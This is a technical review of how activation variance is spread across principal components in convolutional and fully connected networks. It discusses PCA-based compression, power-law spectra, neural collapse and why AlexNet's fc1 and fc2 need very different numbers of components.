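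The flat curve for VGG-15 differs from the collapse that Garg and colleagues found in the last layers of VGG-16 and VGG-19 on similar images. The stricter threshold can't explain the difference, since a layer with 99.9% of its variance in 40 components has 99% in 40 or fewer. One possible reason is the binary format. If only the sign of an activation reaches the next layer, a channel that varies slightly around zero sends as strong a signal as one that varies widely. This strengthens weak directions and flattens the spectrum.

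These counts are limited evidence about ordinary ResNets, which have shortcuts that add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. For CIFAR-100, Chakraborty and colleagues ran PCA on a version without shortcuts because they thought the additions might distort the result. Garg and colleagues excluded ResNets from their method because a direction cut from one layer can return through a shortcut. The 2019 paper also gives a formula that sums squared eigenvalues, although its text and algorithm use plain variances. For the 512-unit example with an exponent of 1, squaring the eigenvalues would reduce the 99% count from 479 to 54.

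Unlike the earlier work, this study compared its chosen layers with randomly chosen ones. Giving two bits to the five layers PCA selected in ResNet-32 produced an average accuracy of 63.75%, while five networks with six or seven randomly chosen layers at two bits reached between 61.04% and 63.46%. The PCA-selected network also used the least energy, but its accuracy lead over the best random network is smaller than the spread between training runs, so a jump in the component count is at most a modest guide to which layers matter.

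### Cutting the input of a fully connected layer

Garg and colleagues left fully connected layers alone. Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, concentrated on them, and their method keeps the components themselves. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by weights W and adds a bias b. They train the network for a few epochs (passes through the training data), run PCA on the inputs, and put the leading components into the columns of a matrix U. With m as the mean input, they replace

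h by (h − m)U, W by UᵀW, and b by b + mW.

If U holds all the principal components, the output is unchanged. If it holds only the first 50, the weight matrix shrinks to 50 rows, and the error comes only from the dropped low-variance directions. U is then frozen, and training continues on the smaller weight matrix.

They varied the width of a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 450 hidden units, the network reached its best accuracy, 98%, and just over 40 components had a variance above 0.1. For a larger network, Conv4, they kept the width fixed and tracked the input to the first fully connected layer during training on CIFAR-10. This input is the output of the last convolutional layer, flattened into 8,192 numbers. After two epochs, about 50 components had a variance above 0.1, and accuracy was 70%. Accuracy peaked at 75% at epoch five, when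 about 200 components were above that threshold. The number kept growing afterwards, while the network only memorised more of its training images.

Waleffe and Rekatsinas conjecture that most of the later directions are noise. But the number of directions above a fixed cut-off of 0.1 also depends on the overall size of the activations. If the spectrum follows a power law with an exponent of 1 and every activation doubles, all variances quadruple, and so does the number above the cut-off. The count could therefore rise from 50 to 200 while the shape of the spectrum stayed the same. A count based on the share of variance would not change in that case.

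The retraining results are more convincing. The researchers cut this input from 8,192 directions to 50 and made milder cuts in the other layers, and accuracy rose from 75.16% to 77.25%. The gain disappeared when they left the first fully connected layer uncut, so the cut seems to have prevented overfitting. The inputs of the second, third and fourth convolutional layers kept 20, 40 and 80 directions out of the original 64, 64 and 128 channels. These are far larger shares, but the flattened input has so many dimensions partly because it lists every channel at 64 positions.

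On ImageNet, they cut the inputs of VGG-19's first two fully connected layers to 350 and 400 directions. The first input is again a flattened convolutional output, with 25,088 numbers. The second is the 4,096 outputs of the first fully connected layer, so the network kept about 10% of that layer's dimensions. Accuracy fell from 70.99% to 70.27%, with each figure coming from a single training run. The result shows that a fully connected layer of this size can lose nine tenths of its dimensions with little loss of accuracy, though the paper doesn't give the share of variance in those 400 directions.

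Convolutional layers tolerated large cuts as well. In a ResNet-20 with four times the usual number of filters, Waleffe and Rekatsinas reduced most inputs in the last two of its three stages to a quarter of their width, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.60% to 93.52%. In a later workshop version, *Principal Component Networks* (2022), they tracked the input to this network's last block and found that at most 42 of its 256 directions had a variance above 5% of the peak value. The directions below such a cut-off can still hold much of the variance. If exactly 42 components exceed 5% of the largest and the spectrum is a pure power law, those 42 hold only about 57% of the variance.

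### Rank measured by lost accuracy

A more recent method does not use variance thresholds. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, an AAAI symposium paper from Apple with a 2025 copyright, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues observe that most weight matrices have nearly full rank, even when the network seems too big for its task. They project a layer's input and output onto their respective leading directions and, for each projection, search for the smallest number of directions that lowers validation accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The smaller of the two numbers is the layer's utilised rank. The search involves no retraining, so it tests the directions that the trained network already has.

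For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the later layers use as few as 23 of 512 dimensions, similar to the 36 to 42 that the earlier variance count gave for VGG-16. Dimension use peaks around layers 4 to 6 in both VGG-11 and VGG-19, and is higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Replacing each layer with a low-rank version reduced both networks to about 2.5 million parameters, from 9 million for VGG-11 and 20 million for VGG-19.

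Networks trained on ImageNet again need more dimensions. ResNet-34 uses 66% of its dimensions on average, ResNet-50 60% and ResNet-101 47%, while their weight matrices have 99% of full rank. These averages combine all layers and depend on the tolerance. The 0.1-point losses also add up over a deep network, and after further training the three ResNets were still 0.7 to 1.0 points below their original accuracy.

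In one layer of VGG-11, keeping 200 of 1,024 input directions left accuracy unchanged, though they held only 80% of what Garg and colleagues at Apple call spectral energy. Their calculation, as described, is uncentred, so spectral energy includes the mean and the share of variance may be even lower. A 99.9% threshold would have kept many directions that were not needed to maintain accuracy.

### 42 and 2,234 components in AlexNet

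*NISP* finds that AlexNet's fc2 needs 2,234 components for 95% of the variance, and uses that count as a rough guide to how many neurons to keep. Its pruning experiments don't test the count, because they remove neurons rather than components, and the share they remove is fixed in advance, such as half. In one experiment, AlexNet lost no accuracy after conv2, conv3 and fc1 were halved and the network was retrained. This result is compatible with a count of 42 or a count in the thousands.

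The figure for fc2 is 53 times the 42 components that hold 80% of the variance in fc1. Much of this difference comes from the higher threshold for fc2, which is 95%. Under the power law fitted to fc1 earlier, with an exponent of 1.33, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% multiplies the fc1 count by 14, to about 600. The threshold doesn't explain the remaining factor of 3.7.

A difference between the two layers might be enough. With an exponent of 1.07 instead of 1.33, fc2 would need about 2,240 components at 95%. At 80% it would need about 420, ten times as many as fc1. Nothing in *NISP* contradicts this, but the gap would be surprisingly large for two neighbouring layers of the same width.

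The nonlinearity is a more likely explanation. The 42 components describe fc1 before the rectifier, and *NISP* doesn't specify whether it used values from before or after it. Its experiments ran in Caffe, a software library whose standard AlexNet overwrites the layer's original sums with the rectifier's output, so values read from fc2 after a full pass would normally be rectified.

Rectification can greatly lengthen the tail. If a unit's input is normally distributed around zero, a linear function of that input predicts only 73% of the variance of the rectified output. The other 27% comes from the bend at zero. If two units' inputs have a correlation of 0.12, about as high as the typical value in fc1 can be, the contributions of the bend have a correlation of only 0.013. This part of the variance is therefore spread over a great many directions, and a count must include most of it to reach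 95%. Real inputs are not exactly normal or centred on zero, but the effect could be large enough to account for the missing factor without any difference between the layers.

Sampling is the least likely explanation. Using too few images makes a spectrum look more concentrated than it is, which would have lowered the count in *NISP*. The count of 42 was probably computed from hundreds of images per unit. Counting components in fc1 and fc2 on the same images, at both thresholds and both before and after the rectifier, would settle the question.

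## Power-law spectra in convolutional and fully connected networks

Converting a component count from one variance threshold to another requires an assumption about the shape of the whole spectrum. This applies, for example, to the counts of 42 and 2,234 components in neighbouring layers of AlexNet. The usual assumption is a power law, which fits the spectra of many layers, including untrained ones, well over part of their range.

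### A random layer keeps the exponent of its inputs

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, study a very simple layer. Its input is a list of v numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the eigenvalues of the input's covariance matrix are of order j^(−α), with α above 1. The layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent, normally distributed random weights, then applies the same function f to each of the d sums. If f is a polynomial of degree p, then with high probability the eigenvalues of the output are

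μⱼ ≍ (log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α,

where ≍ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants that don't depend on v or d. The output therefore has the same exponent as the input. In a linear layer, p is 1 and the logarithm disappears. For higher degrees, the logarithm makes the decay a little slower. Centring the outputs doesn't change the exponent.

The proof starts with the linear case. If H is the covariance matrix of the input and W holds the weights, the output has covariance WᵀHW/d, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as √H(WWᵀ/d)√H. For the leading input directions, WWᵀ/d is close to the identity if there are far fewer of these directions than d, because each entry averages d independent random products. Each leading eigenvalue then stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size. If α > 1, the remaining directions add too little to change the order of magnitude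 of the leading eigenvalues.

A nonlinear f makes products of input directions. Squaring a weighted sum, for example, produces a term for every pair of directions, and the pair (i, k) contributes an eigenvalue of order (ik)^(−α). The decay therefore depends on how many pairs have a small product. There are 236 pairs of different whole numbers with a product of at most 100, and 3,519 with a product of at most 1,000. The rank therefore grows fifteenfold while the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 10^α, whereas under a pure power law with exponent α it would grow tenfold. The extra pairs produce the logarithm in the theorem, and with α = 1.31 they make the slope over this range about −1.12.

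The products also create new dimensions. A hundred input directions form 4,950 pairs, so a quadratic layer can extend the power law to many more units than there are inputs. For a quadratic layer, the theorem requires v to be slightly larger than the square root of d, while a linear layer needs v to be at least d.

The theorem doesn't cover the rectifier (ReLU), which is not a polynomial, and its sharp bounds require very wide layers. These bounds hold only up to a rank proportional to d/log^(p+1)(d), which for a quadratic and 1,024 units is about 3 times an unknown constant. Beyond that rank, the bounds allow further logarithmic factors. Simulations are therefore better evidence than the proof at practical widths. Paquette and colleagues find that the leading part of the spectrum also keeps its exponent with a rectifier, and that replacing normally distributed data with real photographs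 of the same covariance changes that spectrum by only a few per cent.

If α is below 1, the output spectrum may no longer follow a single power law. With a cubic f, for example, the eigenvalues of the linear part come first, then the spectrum drops near rank v and continues with those of the cubic part. For α below 2/3, this drop grows with the number of inputs.

### Slopes in three networks on CIFAR-10

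Paquette and colleagues also followed the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images through three kinds of network, before and after training. The first is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of four fully connected layers of 1,024 units each. The second is a convolutional network (CNN) in the style of VGG, with four blocks of 64 to 512 channels. The third is ResNet-20. The trained networks classified about 58%, 87% and 84% of the test images correctly, respectively.

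For each layer, the researchers computed the covariance of the activations over all 50,000 training images, flattening convolutional maps into one vector per image. No layer had more than 16,384 dimensions, so there were always more images than dimensions. They then fitted a straight line to log eigenvalue against log rank for components 11 to 200. The slope of this line is −α, and for the images themselves it is −1.35.

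| Network | Untrained, range over layers | Untrained, last layer | Trained, flattest layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with rectifiers | flattens at each layer | −0.95 | −0.89 | −1.53 |
| VGG-style CNN | −1.05 to −1.39 | −1.05 | −0.56 | −1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | −1.13 to −1.34 | approaches −1.35 | −0.33 | −1.40 |

Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law within the fitted range, with the line accounting for at least 97.7% of the variation in log variance. But variance fell much faster in some layers than in others. With a slope of −1.53, component 200 has 1.2% of the variance of component 11, while with a slope of −0.33 it has 38%.

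The logarithm in the theorem can explain some of the flattening in untrained networks. For normally distributed data with α = 1.31, a quadratic or cubic function gives a fitted slope between −1.06 and −1.17 over the same components, and one random layer with a rectifier or the S-shaped function tanh flattens the slope by at most 0.26. The slope also depends on other design choices, such as LayerNorm, which subtracts each activation vector's average and then rescales the vector. The fourth layer of an untrained MLP with LayerNorm had a slope of −0.70.

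But the logarithm can't explain the effect of training, because it only makes slopes flatter, and all three trained last layers have steeper slopes than the images. The slopes of the trained middle layers are flatter by up to 1.02, about four times the flattening that one random layer produces.

Flattening the convolutional maps may partly explain the very low slopes in those middle layers. Suppose the channel vectors at each position have a spectrum with α = 1, and the activations at 64 positions vary independently. Each eigenvalue then appears 64 times in the flattened spectrum. Components 11 to 200 include only the four largest distinct values, so the variance falls to a quarter instead of an eighteenth. But real positions are correlated, and the untrained CNN has slopes of −1.05 or steeper even though its maps are flattened too. Training would therefore have to make the positions more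 independent, perhaps because the filters learn to respond to local detail rather than broad areas of colour. The MLP has no positions, and its flattest trained layer, at −0.89, is barely flatter than its untrained last layer.

In these measurements, fully connected and convolutional networks differ less clearly than a simple division into low-rank and high-rank layers would suggest. The last layers of the three trained networks have similar slopes, with the MLP's only slightly steeper. The middle layers differ clearly, but the flattening method may have a large effect there.

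### What components 11 to 200 leave out

The fit skips the first ten components because, in a trained network, they mostly reflect differences between the average activations of CIFAR-10's ten categories and would otherwise dominate the slope. The slopes therefore describe only the tail of the spectrum, and the first ten components can hold almost any share of the variance whatever the slope.

Suppose the eigenvalues of a 1,024-unit layer follow a power law with α = 1.35 throughout. The first ten components hold 69% of the variance, and 28 are needed to reach 80%. If the first ten eigenvalues were ten times larger and the rest stayed the same, the first ten components would hold 96%, and five would be enough for 80%. The fitted slope would be −1.35 in both cases.

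*Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020) instead fitted the exponent to the ten leading components, which held over 95% of the variance. The fully connected network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, with 200 units per layer in most tests. The spectrum dropped sharply around the tenth component, especially in deeper layers. The fitted exponent was below 1 in the first layer and grew with depth.

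A fully connected layer can therefore be strongly low-rank, with 5% of its dimensions holding 95% of the variance. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary networks, because Jiang and colleagues trained each layer separately. Each layer learned only from the errors of its own classifier, which had ten outputs and fixed random weights. This probably pushed every layer towards a ten-dimensional representation, whereas in normal training only the last layer feeds directly into the classifier. The experiment also used MNIST, a very simple set of images.

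A fit to this network's first ten components covers almost all of its variance, while a fit from the eleventh onwards would cover less than 5%. The network's exponents therefore can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 slopes.

### Contraction by weights, expansion by nonlinearities

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) compared activation spectra with the spectra of the trained weights in ResNet-18 and scattering networks. Scattering networks are convolutional networks with fixed spatial filters and learned weights only across channels. They had seven hidden layers for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet in this study.

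Activation spectra had a slope of roughly −1 at every layer they examined. On CIFAR-10, they varied the width over a 64-fold range, and the leading parts of the spectra coincided. A narrow network's spectrum dropped below this slope early, while a wider network's spectrum followed it to higher ranks. Extra width therefore mostly extended the tail, which would raise the number of components needed to meet a strict threshold.

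These slopes are much steeper than those of the flattest trained middle layers in ResNet-20 (−0.33) and the VGG-style CNN (−0.56). One likely reason is that Guth and colleagues use matrices that act across channels at each position, rather than flattened maps. They also describe the slope over the whole spectrum and give no separate value for components 11 to 200.

The weights had very different spectra. Guth and colleagues treated each unit's incoming weights as a vector and analysed the covariance of these vectors. If most of the vectors lie close to a small number of directions, the layer's weighted sums depend mainly on its input's components along those directions. In both the ImageNet scattering network and ResNet-18, the leading eigenvalues of this covariance fell exponentially, on a scale that grew with depth from about 10 to 60 components. The remaining eigenvalues formed a tail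 like that of random weights, though this tail was almost absent in ResNet-18.

Only the exponential part seems to matter for classification. In a smaller scattering network on CIFAR-10, projecting the weights of one layer of width 128 onto about 30 directions did not harm accuracy.

A trained layer thus sharply reduces the number of dimensions, yet the next activation spectrum is again a slowly decaying power law. Two steps increase the number of dimensions. First, a convolution takes its input from a patch of the previous layer's output instead of one position. A 3 × 3 filter on 64 channels takes in 576 numbers, and the scattering network's five fixed filters turn each channel into five. The learned weights then reduce this input to a few dozen important directions. The second step is the nonlinearity, which spreads the resulting sums over many dimensions again.

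A nonlinearity can increase the number of components needed without adding any information. For example, if inputs lie evenly on a circle, two components hold all of their variance. After the inputs pass through a very large number of rectifier units whose weight vectors point evenly in all directions, the outputs have infinitely many components. The first two hold 84% of the variance, the next two 15%, and the rest share less than 1%. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance rises from two to four, and the number needed for 99.9% rises from two to eight.

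This makes it more plausible that the rectifier explains much of the gap between the component counts for AlexNet's fc1 and fc2. If fully connected layers behave like the networks of Guth and colleagues, the sums before the rectifier should need far fewer components than the outputs after it. The comparison is indirect because none of those networks is an AlexNet and their learned weights are almost all convolutional.

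### No natural cutoff at α = 1

Anyone who explains a layer through its principal components has to decide how many to keep. A sharp drop in the spectrum, as in the MNIST network, provides an obvious cutoff, but a power law has no such drop. The table uses 512 dimensions with α = 1 as an example.

| Components kept | Variance explained | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | |
| 2 | 22.0% | 7.3 points |
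| 4 | 30.6% | 8.6 points |
| 8 | 39.9% | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 49.6% | 9.7 points |
| 32 | 59.5% | 9.9 points |
| 64 | 69.6% | 10.1 points |
| 128 | 79.7% | 10.1 points |
| 256 | 89.8% | 10.1 points |
| 512 | 100% | 10.2 points |

After the first few components, each doubling of their number adds about 10 percentage points of explained variance. Going from k to 2k components adds the eigenvalues 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/(2k), which sum to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when k is large. That is about 10% of 6.82, the sum of all 512 eigenvalues. Going from 16 to 32 components therefore adds about as much as going from 256 to 512, but at two minutes per component, the first step takes about half an hour and the second more than eight hours. A person might reasonably stop to save time, but the spectrum has no clear cutoff.

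A common way to choose a cutoff is to plot the eigenvalues and look for the elbow, where a steep fall turns into a long flat stretch. With α = 1, the plot always seems to have an elbow, but its position depends on how many components are plotted. If the axes are scaled to fit the first N components, the curve has a slope of −1 on the page at component √N, so a plot of 100 components appears to bend at the 10th and a plot of 400 at the 20th.

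Other exponents change how many components are needed to reach a given share of the variance, but they don't provide a natural cutoff. In a very wide layer with α = 1.35, each doubling of the components kept captures about 22% of the remaining variance. With α = 1.53, as in the trained MLP's last layer, it captures 31%. An exponential spectrum does have a characteristic scale. If the eigenvalues shrink as e^(−j/30), about 90 components hold 95% of the variance whether the layer has 512 units or 4,096. The weight spectra reported by Guth and colleagues have such a scale, but the activation spectra don't.

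This argument covers only the range where a power law holds. In the trained networks of Paquette and colleagues, that range starts after the ten components linked to the categories, and there may be a break just before it. The short tails in the last block of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 also allow a cutoff. Each layer has to be measured separately to determine whether it has a usable cutoff.

### Incomplete explanation or ranked summary

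The first 20 components of the layer in the table hold about 53% of its variance. Each later component holds at most 0.7%, so omitting any one of them loses little, but together they hold the other 47%. A short list of components therefore arguably does not explain the layer, because it leaves out almost half of what varies from one image to another. Adding a few more would not close the gap, since it takes about 260 components to reach 90%.

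The other view is that no short description of such a layer could be complete, and that principal components at least let us measure the share of variance left out, which is exactly one minus the share explained. The list of components is also easy to extend, because adding the 21st leaves the first 20 unchanged.

The loss can even be calculated for a single image. If a is its activation vector, m the mean and v₁ to v₂₀ the first 20 components, the part left out has squared length

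‖a − m‖² − Σ ((a − m) · vⱼ)².

A list that covers 53% of the variance overall may cover 80% for one photograph and 20% for another. Someone using the list to explain the prediction for a particular photograph could first check how much of the variance it covers for that photograph.

The second view is more useful, as long as the list always comes with the share of variance. But it doesn't justify saying that 20 components explain the layer. The share of variance measures only how much variance is missing, not how much the missing part affects the network's predictions.

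Sampling error also limits how far down the list components can be reliably ranked. At α = 1, neighbouring eigenvalues near rank 100 differ by about 1%. For normally distributed data, the typical error in an estimated eigenvalue is a fraction √(2/n) of its size, where n is the number of samples. With 10,000 images this is 1.4%, which exceeds the gap between neighbours from about rank 70 onwards. A second sample of images could then swap neighbouring components or mix them into new directions. The first 100 components' total share of the variance would remain reliable, but a detailed description of the 95th might not hold in a new sample.

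Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Guth and colleagues trained several copies of the same architecture from different random initializations and rotated their activations to match as closely as possible. In the scattering networks on CIFAR-10, the remaining mismatch shrank at every layer as the width increased. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it also shrank in most layers, but in the last few it remained about as large as the activations. The principal components measured in those last layers may therefore describe one trained copy rather than the architecture.

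### Similar slopes in untrained networks

Ghosh and colleagues found power laws in the middle layers of trained VGG networks, ResNets and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Under what they call mild conditions, networks with α close to 1 did better on new tasks. They link this value of α to recordings from the visual cortex of mice, where the variance of the n-th component falls roughly as 1/n. They suggest using α to judge a network without labelled images.

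But the untrained MLPs of Paquette and colleagues also come close to 1. After four layers, the slope is −0.95 with rectifiers and −1.07 with tanh. In ResNet-20, the last three blocks approach −1.35 before training, and the last layer reaches −1.40 after training. It is therefore hard to tell from these slopes alone which network has been trained.

The theorem explains why this happens. Photographs already have a power-law spectrum, because nearby pixels are similar and broad patterns of light and dark vary more than fine detail. A random layer roughly preserves the spectrum's decay. If the layer is also wide and linear, even its leading components correspond closely to those of the images, so its first component could track overall brightness before any training.

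This doesn't refute the correlation that Ghosh and colleagues report, because α could still help rank trained networks. The theory they cite supports it only indirectly, since it concerns layers with infinitely many dimensions, where α must be at least 1 for the total variance to stay finite. They acknowledge that in a finite layer the total is finite for any α of 0 or more, so α might be of little use for describing the geometry of the activations. A steep slope also doesn't go with high accuracy in the three CIFAR-10 networks, though three are too few to establish a pattern. The MLP has the steepest slope in its last layer and by far the lowest accuracy.

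A better test of learning compares the trained network with an untrained copy, using the same images and the same components. Training steepened the last layer's slope by 0.58 in the MLP and 0.41 in the CNN, but only slightly in ResNet-20. The trained and untrained MLPs differed a little in how their weights and inputs were scaled, but Paquette and colleagues found that this changes the slope by no more than 0.03 in networks with rectifiers. The steepening is therefore an effect of training, at least in the MLP and the CNN. It doesn't identify the patterns that the components represent, because rotating all the activation vectors together leaves every eigenvalue unchanged.

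## Why fully connected layers may use a smaller share of their dimensions

Training steepens the last layer's spectrum in both an MLP and a convolutional network, so where a layer sits in the network may matter as much as its type. We can't separate these two effects in AlexNet, because all its fully connected layers come at the end. They are also much wider than its convolutional layers, and each of their activation vectors covers a whole image instead of one position in it. Any of these differences could help explain why fc1 needs only about 1% of its dimensions to capture 80% of the variance.

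### The shape of the weight matrix

Before the nonlinearity, a layer's outputs can't span more dimensions than the layer has inputs or units. Each conv1 filter in PyTorch's AlexNet takes in an 11 × 11 patch in three colours, or 363 numbers, and there are 64 filters, so the outputs span at most 64 dimensions. fc1 has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 units, so its limit is 4,096. Each limit equals the layer's width, so neither layer has to be low-rank. The AlexNet in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* has 96 filters in conv1, so that layer's limit is 96.

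A matrix of full rank can still spread variance unevenly. If a layer's weights are independent random numbers, the participation ratio (PR) of its sums roughly follows

1/PR(sums) ≈ 1/PR(inputs) + 1/width.

If the inputs varied equally in all directions, random weights would give conv1 a ratio of about 54, or 85% of its width, and fc1 a ratio of about 2,836, or 69%. The shape of the weight matrix therefore makes fc1 use a slightly smaller share of its dimensions, but this effect is far too small to explain fc1's actual ratio, which is at most about 66. Random weights could produce a ratio that low only if the 9,216 inputs already had a ratio of about 67 or less. Either the convolutional layers pass on a very concentrated signal, or training gave fc1 weights that concentrate it.

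### Width

Replacing every unit in a layer with two identical copies would double the layer's width without changing the number of principal components its activations need, so the share of dimensions used would halve. Wide layers have more room for this kind of redundancy, even if the copies are only approximate.

In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020) define a layer's saturation as its component count divided by its width. They projected the activations of VGG-19's hidden layers onto their leading components while the network classified CIFAR-10 images. When they kept enough components to explain 99.95% of the variance, they found no significant change in accuracy across 40 trained networks. In total, they kept 1,841 of 5,860 dimensions, or 31%, but the average saturation per layer was 47%. That average weights all layers equally, so the wider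 layers must have tended to use smaller shares. However, VGG-19's widest convolutional layers are also its last ones, so depth rather than width may explain the difference.

A later experiment varied width while keeping each layer's type and position the same. In *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training*, Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) cut the number of filters throughout four VGG networks to as little as a sixteenth. Average saturation at 99% of the variance rose as the networks became narrower. They also trained ResNet-18 on four image datasets, all resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and saturation rose with task difficulty, from MNIST to ImageNet.

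Their test of a fully connected layer gave the opposite result. They varied the second layer of a three-layer network from 8 to 128 units, and in every epoch saturation was higher in the wider layers. The trend might reverse in a much wider layer, since fc1 is 32 times as wide as the largest layer they tested. But the evidence so far that width lowers the share comes from convolutional layers.

Layer width also explains only why the share of dimensions used is low. It can't explain why the number of directions that hold most of the variance in fc1 is itself small, at as few as 42.

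### One position or a whole image

A flattened map includes how a pattern varies across the image, which a channel vector from one position leaves out. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) instead averages each channel over all positions. Like flattening, this gives one vector per image, as in a fully connected layer, but it removes most of the local detail.

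These choices can produce very different counts for the same activations. Suppose a layer is the size of AlexNet's conv5, with 256 channels at 169 positions, and a fifth of the variance at each position comes from properties of the whole image and is spread equally over ten directions. The rest comes from local detail, which varies independently between positions and equally in all 256 directions.

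| Activation vector | Components for 80% of the variance | Possible components |
|---|---|---|
| Channels at one random position | 192 | 256 |
| Channels averaged over positions | 9 | 256 |
| Flattened map | 32,448 | 43,264 |

The layer needs 75% of its dimensions when the analysis uses one-position vectors or flattened maps, but under 4% when it uses averaged vectors. The gap would be smaller for real images, because neighbouring positions are correlated. Still, local detail could make a convolutional layer seem to need a larger share of its dimensions than a fully connected one, even if both carry the same information about the image as a whole.

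Sampling could also hide part of the contrast. Taking conv5 activations from one position at a time limits them to 256 principal components, while fc1 receives the whole pooled map and can respond to how features are arranged in it. Measuring how much fc1 compresses its input would require comparing its 4,096 outputs with the 9,216 values of the flattened pooled map on the same images.

### What depth does before training

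In 2022, Feng, Zheng and colleagues, in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that two quantities never increase with depth. One is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the input change a layer's output. The other is the intrinsic dimension of the activations, the number of coordinates that describe them locally. For the Jacobian, the proof takes two steps. By the chain rule, the Jacobian up to layer k is the product

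J(layers 1 to k) = J(layer k) × J(layers 1 to k − 1),

and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. The theorem applies to any mixture of convolutional and fully connected layers, provided each is smooth almost everywhere.

The theorem allows the rank to stay constant and doesn't limit the number of principal components, so a later layer can need more components than an earlier one. For example, a circle has one intrinsic dimension before and after a layer of rectifiers, but the number of components that hold 99.9% of its variance can rise from two to eight.

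Feng and colleagues also tested single layers with random weights. They fed in noise with 128 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 8,192 numbers, and counted the principal components above a tiny cut-off. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters and a fully connected layer both lost many dimensions, which suggests that the loss isn't specific to fully connected layers. The absolute counts are not very informative, because the batches had 5,000 samples and PCA could not find more than 5,000 dimensions.

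Stacking such layers has a larger effect. Feng and colleagues passed noise through a network of 50 linear layers, each with 1,000 units and random weights, and found that the number of dimensions fell roughly exponentially with depth. The formula for random weights predicts that each layer adds 1/1,000 to the inverse of the participation ratio, so a ratio of 1,000 would fall to about 20 after 50 layers.

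Photographs start with a much steeper spectrum than noise. The same 50 layers lower an input ratio of 10 only to about 6.7. AlexNet has just three fully connected layers, two of them with 4,096 units, so random mixing there would hardly change the ratio. Design choices also matter. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites earlier work in which batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations across a batch of images, prevented a collapse in the rank of untrained networks.

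### Neural collapse

Training is another reason for later layers to be low-rank. A classifier has to separate classes of images and can ignore differences between images of the same class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets do this on seven image datasets. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, continuing after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images.

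They split the covariance of the last hidden layer's activations into two parts:

total covariance = covariance between classes + covariance within classes.

Variation in the activations can be split into differences between the class means and the variation of images around the mean of their own class. As training went on, the variation within classes became very small compared with the variation between them. The class means also moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles between every pair. For three classes, this arrangement is an equilateral triangle, and for four it is a regular tetrahedron. Papyan and colleagues named the process neural collapse.

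C points in this arrangement span C − 1 dimensions, just as a triangle's three corners lie in a plane. The variance is the same in each of these dimensions, so C − 1 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, a fully collapsed layer has nine components with nonzero variance and needs eight of them to reach 80% of the total, however many units it has.

Collapse is a matter of degree, and it begins before the network reaches perfect accuracy on its training images, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024). It can also depend on the images used. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show collapse on test images. Activations from training images could therefore need fewer components than activations from new images.

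In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) trained ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and examined the activations that enter the final fully connected layer. These have 512 dimensions in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, but an effective rank as low as 10. This fits the account above. Their measure doesn't subtract the mean, so nine directions for the differences between the ten classes and one for the mean would give an effective rank of about 10.

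The activations before the fourth and last block have 16,384 dimensions and were not low-rank. A contrast like AlexNet's therefore also appears within the convolutional part of a ResNet, although the two sets of activations differ greatly in size.

Sanyal and colleagues also made the earlier activations fairly low-rank by penalising the distance between the activations and a low-rank projection of them during training. With this penalty before the last block and before the final layer, ResNet-18 reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% without it. Convolutional layers at that depth evidently don't need a high-dimensional representation to classify these images, even if ordinary training produces one.

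### Why collapse doesn't predict 42 components

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so full neural collapse would give 999 equal eigenvalues, and reaching 80% of the variance would take 800 components, 19 times as many as the 42 in fc1. Class structure can therefore explain fc1's low count only if the class means are far from equally spaced. There is little reason to expect full collapse in fc1, because Papyan and colleagues did not test AlexNet, and fc1 lies one layer before the activations they measured in other networks.

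Fully connected layers could use a smaller share of their dimensions because some classes are similar. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, whose average activations are probably much closer to each other than to those of a lorry. Suppose the 1,000 classes form 50 groups of 20, and differences between groups account for 95% of the variance, spread equally over 49 directions. Then 42 components would hold 80% of the variance. Other groupings could match the result for fc1 too, so the match is not evidence for this particular grouping. Running PCA on fc1's 1,000 class means would test the explanation directly.

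Classes can also share directions without looking alike. Feng and colleagues tried to predict a network's score for one ImageNet class from its scores for a few others. In ResNet-50, a weighted sum of five other classes' scores predicted the hamster score. Broccoli had the largest weight of the five, which also included guinea pig, weasel and Angora rabbit.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, offer a reason why several layers in a row might use fewer than C − 1 dimensions. Multiplying matrices of a fixed overall size produces larger class scores if all of them concentrate on the same few directions. For r equally strong directions and L weight matrices, the gain over full collapse is a factor of

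((C − 1)/r)^(L/2).

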